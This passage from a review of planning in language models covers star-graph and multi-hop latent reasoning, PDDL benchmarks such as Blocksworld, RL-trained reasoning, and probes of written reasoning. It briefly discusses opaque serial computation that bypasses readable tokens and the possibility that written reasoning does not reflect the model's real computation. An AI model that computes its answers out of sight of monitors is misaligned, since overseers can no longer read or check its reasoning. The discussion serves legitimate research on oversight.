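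The model had learned to represent nodes on the same branch by similar lists of numbers, although it had seen most of them only in separate pairs. It could choose the first node by picking the neighbour of the centre whose representation was most similar to the target's, and it probably did not trace these paths one step at a time. When the researchers prevented the model from adjusting its representations of the nodes during training, it failed.

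This similarity works more like the value $V(s')$ than like a prediction of the next state, because it indicates which neighbouring node is closer to the goal. A model that knows an environment well may therefore choose a good first move towards a distant goal with very little search, and would not be subject to the depth ceiling for unfamiliar graphs. So far, the evidence for this comes from small networks and artificial graphs.

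### Chaining facts from memory

Questions that combine several facts test whether language models can use their own knowledge in this way. To name the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died, a model has to recall that he died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Each step is called a hop.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught invented facts to models including GPT-4o, so that the models could not have seen the combined answer before. The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing the intermediate step, but could succeed when one of them was real.

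Newer models do better with real facts. Greenblatt (2026) found in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. Every model was at or near chance with four hops. Greenblatt could not fully disable Gemini's reasoning and counted any answer that came back with reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that Gemini sometimes reasoned undetected, which would have inflated its scores.

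Gemini's scores also depended on adding the numbers 1 to 300 after the question. Without them, it scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions. The numbers give the network more token positions at which to calculate in parallel, but they add no layers and contain no information about the answer.

Greenblatt also gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables of all the necessary facts, which made the task more like a star graph. With the problem and tables repeated in the prompt, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop problem correctly, and over 75% of the four-hop problems. Recalling the facts therefore seems to be a large part of the difficulty. An agent that has just read the relevant files may be able to plan more steps ahead than one relying on memory.

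Smaller models can struggle to chain facts even when the prompt supplies them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with only general-purpose training. They almost always gave a person's birth year correctly when the prompt stated it directly. When they had to find it through one other person, only transformers with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training reached about 50%, and most of the other models were near chance. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of those transformers' advantage over chance.

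These tests measure what models have learned to do, which may be far less than their design allows. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes a way to estimate what the design allows, by finding the longest chain of calculation a model can perform without passing through something a person could read, such as a written token. Redwood, a safety research group, wants AI companies to publish this kind of information because a new design could lengthen the chain considerably. The star-graph results come from ordinary transformers, so they would be a poor guide to a model that could pass its activations back through its layers many times before writing a word.

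## Classical planning benchmarks from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro

The graph puzzles measured how far ahead a model can look without writing anything down. In tests from automated planning, an older branch of AI research, a model can usually reason in writing before it answers and is scored only on its final plan. Researchers have run such tests on successive generations of language models since GPT-3, so the results are a good record of progress, although they measure only behaviour.

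### A planning task in PDDL

Researchers write these tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation that uses two files. The domain file lists the kinds of facts that can be true and the available actions. The task file names the objects, the facts true at the start and the facts that must be true at the end.

The best-known domain is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table. Suppose block C is on block A, block B is next to them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the hand can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it adds and deletes. The hand can unstack C from A only if C is on A, nothing is on C, and the hand is empty. The action deletes these three facts and adds the facts that the hand is holding C and that nothing is on A.

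If a state $s$ is the set of facts that are currently true, the state after action $a$ is

$$s'=\bigl(s\setminus \mathrm{del}(a)\bigr)\cup \mathrm{add}(a)\qquad\text{provided that }\mathrm{pre}(a)\subseteq s$$

If all of an action's preconditions are true in the current state, the next state is the current one minus the facts the action deletes, plus the facts it adds.

A valid plan for the example has six actions: unstack C from A, put C on the table, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, and stack A on B. The order matters because if the hand puts A on B first, it has to take A off again before it can move B onto C.

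A program called VAL can check any plan by applying this rule to each action in turn, then testing whether the goal facts are true. It accepts every valid plan, so researchers don't need a reference solution.

Dedicated planning programs such as Fast Downward use the same rule to predict the state after each possible action. They then estimate how far each state is from the goal to decide which to explore next, so they have all four marks of planning. A language model receives the same files, or an English version of them, so the world model comes with the task, as it did with the star graphs.

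### The disguised-name test

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's models 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks. GPT-3 solved 6. GPT-4 solved 210 when the tasks were in English and 106 when they were in PDDL. The researchers also gave 50 people one task each, and 39 found a valid plan.

They then disguised the tasks by changing the names but not the logic. "Pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", and "planet" meant that a block was on the table. GPT-4 solved 1 of 600 tasks with these names and none when the names were random strings. *PlanBench* (2022), which presents the tasks as a public benchmark, reports that adding a worked example to the prompt raised those results to 26 and 12. The disguise doesn't affect a dedicated planner, which doesn't use the meanings of names. Drew McDermott had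 introduced this kind of disguise to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs did not depend on knowing particular domains.

Valmeekam and Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads the group, concluded that the models were retrieving plans similar to those in their training data rather than reasoning out new ones. They argued that a planner has to know which actions exist and what they do, and has to order them so that no action interferes with another. Language models learn a lot about actions from their training text, but ordering the actions requires search, which the group thought the models could not do. The disguise changes only the names, so it should not have affected a system that reasoned about the order.

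Two further results supported this. Training GPT-3 on solved Blocksworld tasks raised its score to only 122 out of 600. A follow-up paper, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), included in the prompt a translation of the disguised names into the ordinary Blocksworld ones. If GPT-4 could both translate the names and stack blocks, it should have recovered most of its usual score of about a third, but it reached only 10%.

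These results were good evidence that GPT-4 could not plan reliably, but weaker evidence that any system affected by names must be retrieving plans from memory. The 50 people saw only ordinary Blocksworld, and many of them might have struggled with the same puzzle under misleading names. Such names could interfere with reasoning as well as retrieval, and later work on a reasoning model suggests that they do interfere with reasoning.

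### Reasoning models and the disguise

OpenAI's o1-preview was the first model to do well on these tests. Valmeekam and colleagues found that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary tasks, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random strings. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) added Logistics, a domain in which trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages. o1-preview's score in this domain fell from 94% to 52% when the names were disguised. The group accepted that o1 was a different kind of system, calling it an approximate reasoner and its predecessors approximate retrievers.

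o1-preview was still unreliable on long or unsolvable tasks. It solved 23.6% of 110 ordinary Blocksworld tasks that needed at least 20 steps. Of 100 tasks made unsolvable by adding a goal that contradicted the others, it recognised 27 as unsolvable and produced a full plan for 54. Running it on 100 tasks cost $42, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward solved all 600 ordinary tasks on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

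*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine models on 93 problems from past planning competitions. The best two, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, each solved 63.4%. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all but two of the problems.

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) examines what the disguise does inside QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba. The model solved 96% of ordinary four-block tasks, but its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% across 15 sets of disguised names. It did worst when the new words suggested reversible pairs, such as "open" and "close", or belonged together in a story about gardening or a trial. The new words' meanings evidently made the tasks harder, since all sets of unrelated words should have been about equally hard if the disguise only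 removed familiar cues.

The researchers then averaged the model's activations wherever it mentioned a given action. As the reasoning went on, the activations for "attack" and for the other disguised names of "pick up" became more alike, and their similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. To test whether this affected performance, the researchers injected these later activations into the early reasoning on other puzzles. Accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 43%.

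That is causal evidence that QwQ works out what unfamiliar action names stand for and uses the result. Such a representation is part of a world model, though the experiment doesn't show the model comparing the outcomes of different actions. The adaptation seems to come from reading a long text about the problem rather than from special training, because QwQ's base model showed nearly the same change when it processed QwQ's reasoning.

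One of the 15 sets of names consisted of random strings. QwQ recognised this version of the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated it, although the random strings should have made it the purest test. The model used about 2,000 tokens, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for the other disguises. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that it had seen some version of the disguised benchmark in training.

### New tasks and stronger opponents

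The old benchmark's tasks were small, and some had probably entered the training data. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) addressed both problems with 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Its Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, compared with five in the standard PlanBench set. The paper was first released in November 2025 and later revised to cover newer models.

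Each language model received the PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked every plan. The comparison planners were LAMA, a common baseline, and two winners of the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task.

| System | Solved, ordinary names (of 360) | Solved, random strings as names |
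|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, while GPT-5 did as well as the planner LAMA, so the claim that language models fail even at simple planning tasks is out of date. Several of the plans exceed 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one of 1,729 steps in Miconic, a domain about moving passengers by lift.

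Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu is less secure because it comes from two domains: Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches to children with allergies, and Spanner, which involves collecting spanners and tightening nuts at a gate. Gemini solved 89 of the 90 tasks in these domains, and Scorpion Maidu solved 53. In the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini 156. Corrêa and colleagues observe that language models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Spanner, a simple rule such as picking up all the spanners before going to the gate may be enough for every task, however large. A search program that doesn't discover the rule has to deal with a huge number of possible orders for collecting the spanners.

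Another objection is that language models need far more computing resources than the dedicated planners, which run on one processor core and typically finish within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 alone needs over 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. This is a good reason to use a dedicated planner when a task is already written in PDDL, but it has little bearing on whether the language model plans, since a person solving the same tasks would be slow too.

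### Whether the models recognised the puzzles

Random strings did not fully hide the domains from Gemini 3.1 Pro either. Its written reasoning shows that it often identified the puzzle from its structure alone, for example recognising Sokoban from a grid on which an agent pushes things. It did this consistently in Blocksworld, Floortile (robots painting tiles), Sokoban and Transport (vehicles delivering packages), but never in Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. In the first four, it may have used strategies learned in training.

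Recognition does not explain the high score, however. Gemini solved seven fewer tasks in disguise both in the four domains it never identified (134, down from 141) and in the four it did (97, down from 104). It solved four more Transport tasks in disguise, which gives an idea of how much the results vary by chance when each task gets one attempt. Recognising Sokoban also doesn't provide the solution to a new level.

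*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) still reads the losses as the sceptics did, holding that the drop under disguise confirms that recent progress rests on knowledge of the world and not on symbolic search. The results for GPT-5, which lost 26% of its solved tasks, and DeepSeek-R1, which lost 41%, give this reading some support. It is hard to apply to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lost 6% and still solved 231 tasks with meaningless names. Gemini did write much more on the disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens, so familiar names seem to reduce the reasoning it needs, even though it can solve most of the same tasks without them.

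### What a correct long plan reveals

A model that got each step right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, would complete only 13% of 200-step plans. A model that regularly produces valid plans of this length must therefore have a reliable way of ensuring that each action is possible at the point where it occurs. Retrieval of a stored plan is no longer a plausible explanation, because the tasks were new and differed in their details.

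But a model can produce a valid plan without comparing outcomes. Corrêa and colleagues found that in Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. This strategy always works, and because the top block of any tower is free to move, the model never has to predict whether a move will cause trouble later. The strategy is a model-free policy in the sense defined at the start, even though it produces a long and correct plan.

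This strategy can produce needlessly long plans because it doesn't compare alternatives. Suppose ten blocks are already stacked in the right order and the goal is to put one more on top. A planner that compared alternatives would pick up the last block and place it, which takes two actions. Clearing everything first takes 38 actions, with 18 to dismantle the tower, 18 to rebuild it and 2 to add the last block. Both plans pass the validator, so a test that counts only valid plans gives them the same score.

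Sokoban is more informative, because one careless push can make a level unsolvable and no comparable rule prevents this. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 levels, and 14 when they were disguised, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22. To solve a hard level in one attempt, a system has to detect dead ends before it commits to a final list of moves. Gemini probably does this in its written reasoning, where it can try a sequence and abandon it, though that text may not show how it reached the plan. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, solved none of the levels. These results are therefore no evidence that the latent planning seen in star graphs extends to hundreds of steps.

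### When the shortest plan needs no comparison

A test that rewards short plans should be better at detecting a comparison. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, ran one on Gemini 3 Pro at Google DeepMind. In their Blocksworld tasks, the model has to dig target blocks out of separate towers and stack them in a given order. The smallest possible number of actions is

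$$C_{\text{opt}}=\sum_{b\in T}2\,\mathrm{depth}(b)+2\,(|T|-1)$$

where $T$ is the set of target blocks and $\mathrm{depth}(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of target $b$. Every covering block takes two actions to move to the table, and every target after the first takes two to put in place. With three targets under one, three and two blocks, the minimum is 2 × 6 + 2 × 2 = 16.

Bohnet and colleagues report that Gemini matched this minimum on tasks with more than 100 targets, while LAMA began to fail or give longer plans at about 25. They also rewrote the tasks as abstract graph puzzles that don't mention blocks or towers. The puzzles resemble the star graphs, with the table as the centre and each tower as a branch. Gemini still found shortest plans for these puzzles, but began to fail at around 90 targets.

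The paper describes Gemini's successful plans as staying exactly at the minimum length, which doesn't fully match its report that the model solved about 58% of these tasks and only 21% optimally. Even if every successful plan were as short as possible, finding them would not require comparing alternative plans, because when every target has its own tower, digging out each one and placing it automatically gives the shortest plan.

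The researchers also tried a version with two targets in each tower, where the order of the steps affects the length of the plan. Gemini solved about as many tasks as before, but only 10% optimally, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues think the model has learned the best procedure for the simple case and uses a less efficient one when the targets interfere with each other. That looks more like choosing a familiar method than comparing alternative plans. Corrêa and colleagues also say that dedicated planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find a plan that is guaranteed to be the shortest.

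### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known claim that reasoning models cannot plan came from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles whose difficulty could be increased gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with $N$ disks takes at least $2^N-1$ moves. Another was River Crossing, in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, and nobody may be left with somebody else's partner unless their own partner is there too.

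On every puzzle, accuracy fell to about zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Including the solution method in the prompt did not help. The researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to solve such problems.

Lawsen soon replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three has no solution, so the models had scored zero on puzzles that can't be solved. Long Hanoi solutions also exceeded the output limit of 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens per move, 15 disks would take some 330,000. Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, and several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

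The first objection was right, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible cases from a revised version of their paper, along with Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But their answer to the second objection is convincing. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, well within the limit, and with eight disks the first illegal move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. Stopping early to save space would leave the list of moves unfinished, but it wouldn't cause an illegal move near the beginning.

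Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still struggled with about eight disks or more. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it did far better than Apple's results suggested, and reliably transported 100 pairs in a four-person boat. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work.

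This pattern fits the Blocksworld results. With a larger boat, a solver can repeat one simple routine for any number of pairs. It has to search for the rare sequence that works when the boat is smaller, so the difficulty comes from the search rather than the length of the solution.

For the same reason, the Tower of Hanoi was a poor test for either side. As Lawsen points out, a short rule determines each move, so a long solution requires accuracy but hardly any choice. Failure at move 40 shows that a model lost track of the disks, while a correct program may show only that it remembered one of the most common exercises in programming textbooks. Neither result shows whether the model can compare the outcomes of different moves. The puzzle size at which models fail has also shifted since. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the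 small model GPT-5-mini solved 73% of Hanoi puzzles of increasing size.

### Conflicting scores on PlanBench

In the same paper, La Malfa and colleagues gave two 2025–26 models four sets of PlanBench tasks, two of them disguised. Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved between 97% and 99% of each set. GPT-5.4, although newer than the GPT-5 in Corrêa's study, solved only 49% of the ordinary Logistics tasks, 33% of disguised Blocksworld and 7% of disguised Logistics.

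GPT-5.4 averaged 28% on the same four sets, while GPT-5-mini, which is older and much smaller, averaged 77%. This reversal could come from a difference in how much the models reasoned before answering, or from the grading, so the low score does not show that GPT-5.4 cannot plan. Another language model, rather than VAL, judged whether each plan agreed with a reference answer. When it graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the score for a set varied by 6 to 10 percentage points. Such a judge may also reject a valid plan because it differs from the reference.

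La Malfa and colleagues also built a scaffold in which the model writes the PDDL files and an ordinary planner finds the plan. With this scaffold, GPT-5.4 scored 100% on three of the sets and 90% on the fourth. The model evidently understood the tasks well enough to describe them formally, but the outside program did the planning.

### Tasks that do not supply the whole world model

In all of these tests, the model gets a complete description of its world and can write its plan in advance. But an agent doing practical work often has to find out the current state of its environment and change its plan when an action fails.

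*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) compared agents that write a whole plan first with agents that act step by step. The paper described tasks in ordinary language and used a hidden PDDL model to check whether each action was possible and whether the agent had reached its goal. It tested four models with many prompts and agent designs. The best combination solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it could write the whole plan first, but the best result was 40% when agents had to act step by step. The step-by-step agents mostly acted without checking the state, although they could have. The choice of model mattered more than the prompt or the agent design.

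This weakness is surprising, since an agent that acts step by step gets more information than one that plans without feedback. A system that chose actions by predicting their results would have good reason to check the state whenever it was unsure of it. The low score suggests that an agent that can write out a plan does not necessarily use that ability when it acts.

*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026) reports similar trouble in a game where the player travels from one Wikipedia article to another by following links. The model has no map, so it has to guess from general knowledge where a link may lead. Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in fewer than 30% of the hardest games. They usually began with a sensible strategy, but after a wrong turn they tended to go in loops. Among open models without reasoning training, a separate test of factual knowledge predicted success well.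 But the success rates of reasoning models differed by up to 20 percentage points from those of non-reasoning models with similar knowledge. The paper attributes this difference to reasoning training, which is plausible, but comparing different models cannot establish it.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts the player in a series of small games without instructions. The player has to discover by acting what each action does and what counts as winning. These correspond to $\hat{P}$ and the goal in the planning formula, both of which a PDDL task supplies. Success in few moves would therefore be evidence that the player had learned a world model and used it, which no PDDL score can provide. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a player that explores badly may never learn enough about a game to plan.

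## Whether written reasoning contains the plan

The models that do best on planning benchmarks usually write at length before they answer. Some of this text reads like a search, in which the model tries an option, finds a problem and tries another. If the model reaches its answer through this written search, researchers can read the plan in the text. But a model could write something that looks like a search while computing its answer another way in its activations.

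### Searching for a number in text

In the number puzzle Countdown, the player adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides the given numbers to reach a target. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, use the example of making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4.

A model might begin by writing 30 + 3 = 33, which is 1 more than the target of 32. The remaining numbers, 25 and 4, can't make 1, so the model backtracks, abandoning this attempt. It could then work back from the target, which is called backward chaining. Since 32 = 8 × 4, it can set itself the subgoal of making 8 from the other three numbers. Because 30 − 25 = 5 and 5 + 3 = 8, the answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model can then verify that this equals 32 and uses each number once.

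Working backward greatly reduces the search. There are six ways to choose the first pair of numbers, and each pair has up to six results (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients). Counting the later choices the same way gives up to 3,888 sequences of operations. If the last operation is multiplying by 4, at most 108 remain.

In terms of the planning formula, "33" is a predicted state and "1 too many" is a rough estimate of its value. Writing them down helps the model get around the limited depth of a forward pass. Failed attempts also stay in the text, so the model can avoid repeating them. No outside program has to manage the search.

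### How rewarding correct answers lengthens the text

The best-known evidence that models can learn to write this way comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* how they trained it from a base model on problems with checkable answers. They rewarded correct answers and the use of a fixed format that separated the reasoning from the answer. They did not reward any particular way of reasoning or give the model worked examples to imitate.

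The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. If attempt $i$ earned reward $r_i$, its score was

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}$$

where "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its score is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. Leaving the format reward aside, each correct attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the attempts that include checks are correct more often, checking becomes more common, even though nobody rewarded it directly. If all 16 attempts fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

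During training, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew much longer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer account of the same work, reports that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became much more common after step 8,000.

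The researchers highlight what they call an "aha moment", in which the model interrupted its work on an equation with several "waits" and started again. But in the passage they print, the second attempt begins with the same algebra as the first, so the passage does not show the model finding a better approach. The timing of the "waits" is also hard to interpret. At step 8,200, the researchers doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens. They attribute a jump in both length and accuracy to this change, which may also have led to more second attempts.

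The length of a response is weak evidence of search. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that training favours long responses when it spreads the final reward evenly over all the tokens. If they are right, some of the increase in length comes from how training assigns credit, and doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned to reason better.

"Without demonstrations" also applies only to the reinforcement learning. The base model's training data already included a great deal of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages in it contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek did train the released model, DeepSeek-R1, on demonstrations. It had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, then used the results as a pattern for more examples. The company warns that the model's vivid, humanlike style mainly reflects this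 engineering.

### What a model needs before this training works

Gandhi and colleagues show how much the results of reinforcement learning depend on the base model. They trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, in the same way on Countdown. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%.

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already verified, backtracked, set subgoals and chained backward more often than Llama did. To test whether this explained the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions that displayed these behaviours. Llama then improved as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning. It did equally well when every example solution was wrong but still displayed the behaviours. When the examples contained only empty reasoning, or placeholder tokens of the same total length,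 Llama's score stayed at about 30–35%.

The placeholder result suggests that extra text alone was not enough, and that Llama needed behaviours worth reinforcing. The researchers also supplied these behaviours without Countdown examples. They selected mathematical web pages containing them, had another model rewrite the pages as questions with worked reasoning, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the result. Llama again caught up with Qwen, while a version trained on pages with few of these behaviours improved much less.

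Some of the four behaviours were more useful than others. When the example solutions contained all four, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened setting subgoals and backward chaining. Backward chaining may still be useful in other tasks, because Countdown can reward a model for trying many combinations quickly.

Late in training, Qwen also stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". It still listed one attempt after another until it found a correct one, but without stating why the others failed.

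### New ability or better selection

Gandhi's results suggest that reinforcement learning builds on behaviour the base model already has. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, go further and argue that current training of this kind adds no fundamentally new reasoning. They measured the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts, known as pass@k. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, this is

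$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After training, it solves one 80% of the time and never solves the other. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 2% to 40%. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the base model has a 99% chance of solving each, while the trained model still solves only one.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but their base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32B base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses could explain some successes, so the researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of 25 problems,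 at least one solution had sound reasoning. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's reasoning expanded the range of problems it could solve.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues the opposite view, that reinforcement learning can create solutions the base model lacked by making it better at the simple steps involved. For example, a model that gets each step right half the time completes a 20-step solution about once in a million attempts. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it succeeds in 12% of attempts. The paper also points to experiments on Countdown and similar artificial tasks in which pass@k rose substantially after training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that training can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

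Part of this dispute is about what counts as new. A solution that appears once in a million attempts is "in" the base model because it has some probability, but it is too rare to use. Yue's results are persuasive for the models tested, which had at most 32 billion parameters, and they show that better scores alone don't prove a new ability. They do not establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general, and Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training and interaction with an environment might overcome the limit they observed.

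More recently, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, located the choices that reinforcement learning changes in a 4B Qwen base model. Their training raised the model's average score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This happened at only about 4% of positions, yet the score rose to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from training.

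The trained model always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35% of the gain. The later replacements added another 5.2 percentage points. A control kept the opening but inserted the base model's own first choice at the points of disagreement. It scored only 14.7%, so the trained model's particular choices mattered.

This supports the view that training mostly improves selection, since the base model could write nearly all of a good solution. Zhang and colleagues also tested a method that resamples parts of the base model's text to favour solutions to which the model assigns high probability. It helped on easier problems but gave no consistent improvement on AIME. The trained model therefore seems to have learned which continuations are worth pursuing, something the base model's own probabilities did not show. However, the resampling method also produced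 more repetitive and unfinished answers, so it may have been a poor test on long solutions.

Whether training created the search or selected it matters less for planning. A model that learned backtracking from human writing may still use it to find an answer nobody has written down. So Byrnes's claim that later training mostly selects among existing patterns could be true even of a model that searches when it runs.

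### How far ahead the model looks while it writes

If a model works out its whole solution internally before writing it down, its activations should reveal the answer early. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 kinds of task in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, a study from Tencent. They used Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen model that they had trained by reinforcement learning on the tasks. At each point in the written reasoning, they used probes on the activations to try to predict the final answer, the next eight tokens and the total length of the reasoning.

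In one task, the model had to say whether a digit appeared an odd or even number of times in a list. It did this by going through the list and keeping count. For the smaller model, the probe's predictions were as follows, where 0.5 is chance:

| Point in the written reasoning | Probability the probe gave the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Three digits left to count | 0.49 |
| Two digits left | 0.51 |
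| One digit left | 0.51 |
| Last digit counted | 0.97 |

The probe found nothing until the model had finished writing out the count. Similarly, when the model had to follow connections between nodes to find out whether two of them belonged to the same loop, the probe could read the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or loop.

On general-knowledge questions, the probes could often predict the answer from the first few tokens. These early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when told not to reason first, so Xu and colleagues interpret them as a rough impression rather than a worked-out plan. This helps explain why Dong and colleagues could predict properties of a response before it began.

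The other probes also found only short-range foresight. The correct token was among a probe's top five guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy generally fell for later tokens. It fell less on tasks whose written steps follow a fixed pattern. Predictions of the reasoning's total length were mostly unreliable, except on the counting task, where that length can be inferred from the length of the list.

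These results suggest that on multi-step problems, the model usually works out its solution as it writes. It could still start with a general plan, just as someone counting digits knows how they will proceed before they know the answer. A probe for the answer can't detect this kind of plan. Each probe also read the activations at a single token, so it could have missed a plan spread over several. But if the model had finished the calculation before writing, the probes would probably have detected some sign of the answer earlier.

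Removing the written reasoning gives stronger evidence that it is necessary. When Xu and colleagues had the models answer directly, accuracy on the counting and loop tasks fell to near chance. The models could not do the whole calculation internally, at least not with the training they had received. But this test removes both the written information and the extra computation that comes with writing it, so it can't show which of them the models needed.

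### Training on search records from other mazes

Kambhampati's group, whose work on disguised Blocksworld appeared earlier, separated these two possibilities by training models on text that had nothing to do with the problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used mazes on a 30 × 30 grid and a standard search algorithm called A*. For each cell $n$ it considers, A* calculates

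$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start and $h(n)$ is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. It always explores the cell with the lowest total next. If a cell is 5 steps from the start and 7 from the goal, for example, it has a total of 12 and comes before one with a total of 14. A record of this process lists the cells and their scores, so it contains predicted states, their values and a comparison between them.

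The researchers trained small transformers from scratch to write such a record and then the path. They trained other models on swapped records, so that each maze came with its own correct path but the record of a search through a different maze. They then trained both kinds of model further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths. The table shows the results on new mazes of the type each model had trained on.

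| Type of maze | Records in training | Solved before reinforcement learning | Solved after | Valid records before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97%, 98% |
| Corridors without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0%, 0% |
| Caves with loops | Correct | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81%, 43% |
| Caves with loops | Swapped | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0%, 0% |

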